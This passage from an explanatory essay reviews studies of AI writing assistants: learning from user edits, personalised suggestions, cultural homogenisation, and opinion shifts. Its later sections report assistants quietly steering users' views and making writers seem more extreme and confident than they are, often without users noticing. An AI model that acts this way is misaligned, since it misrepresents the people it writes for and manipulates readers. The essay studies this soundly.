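Developers can also use edits to train the model itself. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model to imitate the edited text with using DPO, as in CollabLLM, to train it to prefer the edited text to the original. Some simulated users corrected everything they disliked, while others corrected only part of it. On summaries, imitating the thorough editors cut later editing by 43 percent, but imitating the partial editors cut it by less than 2 percent. A partial editor's final text still contains things she dislikes, and a model that imitates it learns to reproduce them. Combining both kinds of training cut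 editing of summaries by 78 percent for thorough editors and 62 percent for partial ones, though for emails it did no better than DPO alone.

An edit may also contain something the assistant could not have known. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied medical notes that an AI product had drafted and clinicians had corrected. They estimate that more than 45 percent of the edited notes included information that the AI's input didn't support. In experiments with partly artificial edits to hospital summaries, training on all the edits made models add more unsupported content. Filtering unsupported additions and personal style changes out of the edits kept much of the improvement from training and largely avoided this problem.

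The novelist might add the date of a library reading to an email. An assistant trained to imitate the edited email could start announcing readings that don't exist. But Jeong and colleagues' full filter would not suit her, because they wanted one model for many clinicians and she would want the assistant to learn her style.

AI tools can also learn from edits a standard that many writers share. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used professional writers' corrections to 1,282 AI-written paragraphs to train a model that scores writing quality. Nine experienced writers agreed with the model's choices 66 percent of the time, or 72 percent when the scores differed by more than a point. The shared standard is useful for removing clichés, but a tool that follows it would sometimes replace a phrase that a particular writer had good reasons to keep.

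### Suggestions in the writer's own style

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested personalised suggestions with 176 people, who each wrote three professional texts of at least 200 words: an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a style and tone coach. The AI offered one sentence at a time and only on request. Half the participants first submitted a writing sample, from which GPT-4o extracted five features, such as tone and sentence structure, for the assistant to follow.

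AI text made up about 28 to 30 percent of the final proposals and cover letters. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their sense of ownership 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. They found both texts about 0.9 points less demanding to write than the email. But participants used each kind of help for a different kind of text, so these differences could come from the AI, the genre or both.

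The evidence on personalisation is stronger because the researchers assigned it at random. Personalisation raised people's sense of ownership by 0.43 points, even though it also raised the share of AI text by about five percentage points. Suggestions that fit a writer's style could explain the increase in ownership, but so could submitting a writing sample, which may have led people to expect suggestions that sounded like them.

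The paper's examples make it hard to judge how well the suggestions matched each writer's style. It gives "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact" as a suggestion that suited one writer's formal style, but this could easily have come from the group without personalisation, whose suggestions included "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset".

Participants made fewer edits with AI than without it. This is probably partly because the count included insertions, and participants didn't have to type the sentences they accepted from the AI. Personalisation didn't reliably change the number of edits.

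The writing samples came from before participants used the tool. A product that kept updating its model of a writer's style from her recent texts would learn partly from its own sentences. At the rates in this study, more than a quarter of those texts would be the assistant's wording. This creates the same kind of loop as training an image generator on prompts that users have already adapted to it.

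Writers also differ in which parts of the work they want to control. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, interviewed 15 writers and found that those who cared most about content, such as academics, wanted to own the planning, while creative writers cared more about controlling how they turned ideas into sentences and revised them. An assistant that suggests sentences may therefore suit an academic better than a novelist, even if it imitates the novelist's style well.

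### How suggestions change style

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether an assistant makes people from different cultures write more alike. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. A random group in each country received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

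Indian and American texts were more similar when written with AI. Their average similarity, calculated with the same formula as the DALL-E picture scores, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A program trained to tell which country a text came from was right for 90.6 percent of texts written without AI and 83.5 percent of those written with it. For the leave request, which gives little reason to mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Always guessing "India" would have been right 55 percent of the time.

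The similarity result is less certain than it looks, because the researchers treated thousands of pairs of texts from only 118 people as independent. However, the program's lower accuracy supports the same conclusion. Indian participants' texts also moved further toward unaided American writing than American participants' texts moved toward unaided Indian writing, though both shifts were small.

For example, one text about the Hindu festival Diwali, written without AI, describes worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. One written with AI also mentions lamps, but has more about family gatherings, gifts, and "happiness and warmth". Better grammar doesn't explain the convergence, since AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

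Participants in both countries often edited the suggestions they had accepted, but their writing still converged. Indian participants changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5 percent of texts, compared with 59.4 percent for Americans. The paper treats this difference as reliable, but only by counting 100 resamplings of the same texts as separate evidence, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

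### How suggestions change opinions

Suggestions can also affect what people argue. According to *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), earlier experiments found that people wrote more positive reviews with an assistant biased toward positive wording, and more negative ones when the assistant's bias was reversed. Longer suggestions may have more influence than short ones. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports that an assistant with a built-in opinion shifted people's views as well as their text.

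Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, used 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions to study how AI suggestions influence writers. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central part of writing and replaced some of the work of forming ideas and putting them into words. The writers didn't notice the AI's influence. They felt in full control because they could always change the final text.

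### Text that writers had approved

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested how much that freedom to edit protects users. In their main study, 1,501 people in the UK gave their views on three political proposals each. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph. The researchers told participants to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

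Participants edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. The researchers had planned to analyse how much people changed, but because edits were much rarer and smaller than expected, they instead analysed whether people changed anything. Participants preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63 percent of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

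Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had been involved. The main comparison left out AI paragraphs that the writers had liked less than their own. On 100-point scales, readers rated writers 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident when they read the AI-assisted paragraphs than when they read the same writers' own words. They rated the AI-assisted text 23.4 points more informative. They also thought its writers were more educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers, and saw less anger in the writing.

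AI made writers seem more alike, mainly by changing those who differed most from its usual style. People whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while people who already sounded confident gained 2.6. The changes were smaller, but still present, when the AI worked from the person's whole paragraph.

These writers had little at stake, and someone signing a letter to a newspaper might edit more. Some AI paragraphs may also have corrected a false impression, for instance by expressing a firm view that the writer had struggled to put into words. The agreement ratings can be used to check this, because they don't depend on writing skill. If a writer rated her agreement at 60 and readers estimated 62 from her own paragraph but 75 from the AI's, the AI's version misrepresented her view.

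### Why few edits are ambiguous

Learning from edits rests on the assumption, stated by Misra and colleagues, that the more a user has to edit a response, the worse it was. That is reasonable when a writer makes a correction, but an unedited response wasn't necessarily good. Participants in Röttger and colleagues' study left 77 percent of the AI's paragraphs unedited, including many that made them seem more extreme than their own writing did.

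Suppose the novelist's assistant at first writes drafts that differ from her style in 20 places, and she fixes 80 percent of them. Three months later she makes half as many edits. With invented numbers, at least three explanations give the same count:

| Situation | Differences from her original style | Differences from her present style | Share she fixes | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20 | 80% | 16 |
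| The assistant has learned her style | 10 | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| She has stopped correcting some things | 20 | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Her style has moved toward the assistant's | 20 | 10 | 80% | 8 |

Only the second row shows the AI adjusting to the writer. If she didn't choose the change in the last row, it is drift. CIPHER's rule treats all three alike. Once her edits fall below the set amount, it stores the preference it had just used as if she had confirmed it. The rule is reasonable because a language model that tried to explain a nearly unedited draft might conclude that she has no preferences. But if she is merely tired of correcting drafts, CIPHER records its own guess as her preference.

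People can become more accepting of a tool even when it learns nothing about them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot used a survey about them, another group's remembered earlier conversations, and a third group's kept no information from one day to the next. Over the five days, all three groups became slightly more willing to take the chatbot's advice and came to find it more useful and competent. At the start, people with personalised chatbots were less willing to take their advice than the third group was.

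Relationship advice is very different from editing prose, and the study measured what people reported about taking advice. Still, it gives developers a reason not to credit personalisation whenever users edit less. In a separate task about unusual uses for a household object, people whose chatbot had a memory accepted somewhat more of the AI's plausible ideas than people without personalisation. That result was exploratory, and they accepted no more of the AI's impossible ideas.

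### A test that could separate them

Participants in Röttger and colleagues' study wrote their own paragraph before seeing the AI's, so the researchers could compare the text people accepted with what they would have written alone. However, the study covers a single session, and in daily use, having people write each passage themselves first would defeat the purpose of an assistant.

A longer study could randomly give half the writers an assistant that learns from them and the other half a fixed one, as in the imagined trial with 100 illustrators. If the writers with the fixed assistant edit its suggestions less over time, and the tasks haven't become easier, the writers must have changed. If editing falls more in the other group, that would show that the assistant's learning had an additional effect, though this could be because its suggestions match the writers better or because they are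 harder to resist.

The researchers could find out which by occasionally giving writers a draft from the original, unpersonalised assistant. This works like the replays in the DALL-E experiment, except that the aim is to test whether the person has changed. In the example above, the novelist would make 16 edits to such a draft if the assistant had learned her style and she hadn't changed, but only 8 if she had stopped correcting some things or her style had changed.

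A study could distinguish those last two possibilities by having the writer produce a short text without AI every month. Her unaided writing should change if her style has moved, but not if she has only stopped making corrections. The study would also need a group that never used an assistant, since writers' styles change anyway.

### Whether influence is a problem

Human editors change writers' styles and co-authors change each other's minds, and many writers seek out both. Goodarzi (2026) argues in *Peeling Back the Layers* that human-AI creative work should aim for similar mutual influence and produce results that go beyond the person's original intentions. By that standard, an assistant that never changed what a novelist wrote would be a poor collaborator.

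Some of the evidence supports this view. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, Indian participants used a more varied vocabulary with AI, which they might welcome. According to the paper on the 2023 experiment with opinionated assistants, the shift in participants' opinions was probably temporary and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising. A change in what someone wants may also mean they have discovered what they prefer, as with clarification and steering in music.

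But a human editor's changes are usually visible, and the novelist can ask for reasons or find another editor. Bhat's writers didn't notice they were being influenced. Changing assistants might not help either, since the three models in Röttger and colleagues' study nearly always altered readers' impressions in the same direction. A small shift in style that may be harmless in one person's writing would reduce the variety available to everyone if it happened in the writing of millions. Goodarzi shares this worry and suggests that assistants sometimes pause or ask questions so that people don't rush to accept the first suggestion.

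Writing assistants also influence readers, who never agreed to it. In a follow-up by Röttger and colleagues, AI paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human paragraphs did. This difference was larger where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and disappeared where the AI had changed that little.

A reasonable test of acceptable influence is whether the writer would approve of the change if she knew about it. Participants in Röttger and colleagues' study mostly did not want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme. Yet when the researchers warned a new group that this tends to happen, people edited no more often and were just as likely to prefer the AI's text. They may have thought the clearer writing was worth seeming more extreme. They may also have assumed that their own paragraph was an exception, since the warnings described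 what AI tends to do and nobody showed them how readers had understood their paragraph.

The researchers then had the AI write several versions of each paragraph and used models trained on the earlier readers' ratings to choose the one predicted to best preserve the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. It also made the writers seem less confident and their text less clear than the usual AI version did, and people preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent. A developer who judges an assistant by how often writers accept its text would therefore have a reason to leave the exaggeration in.
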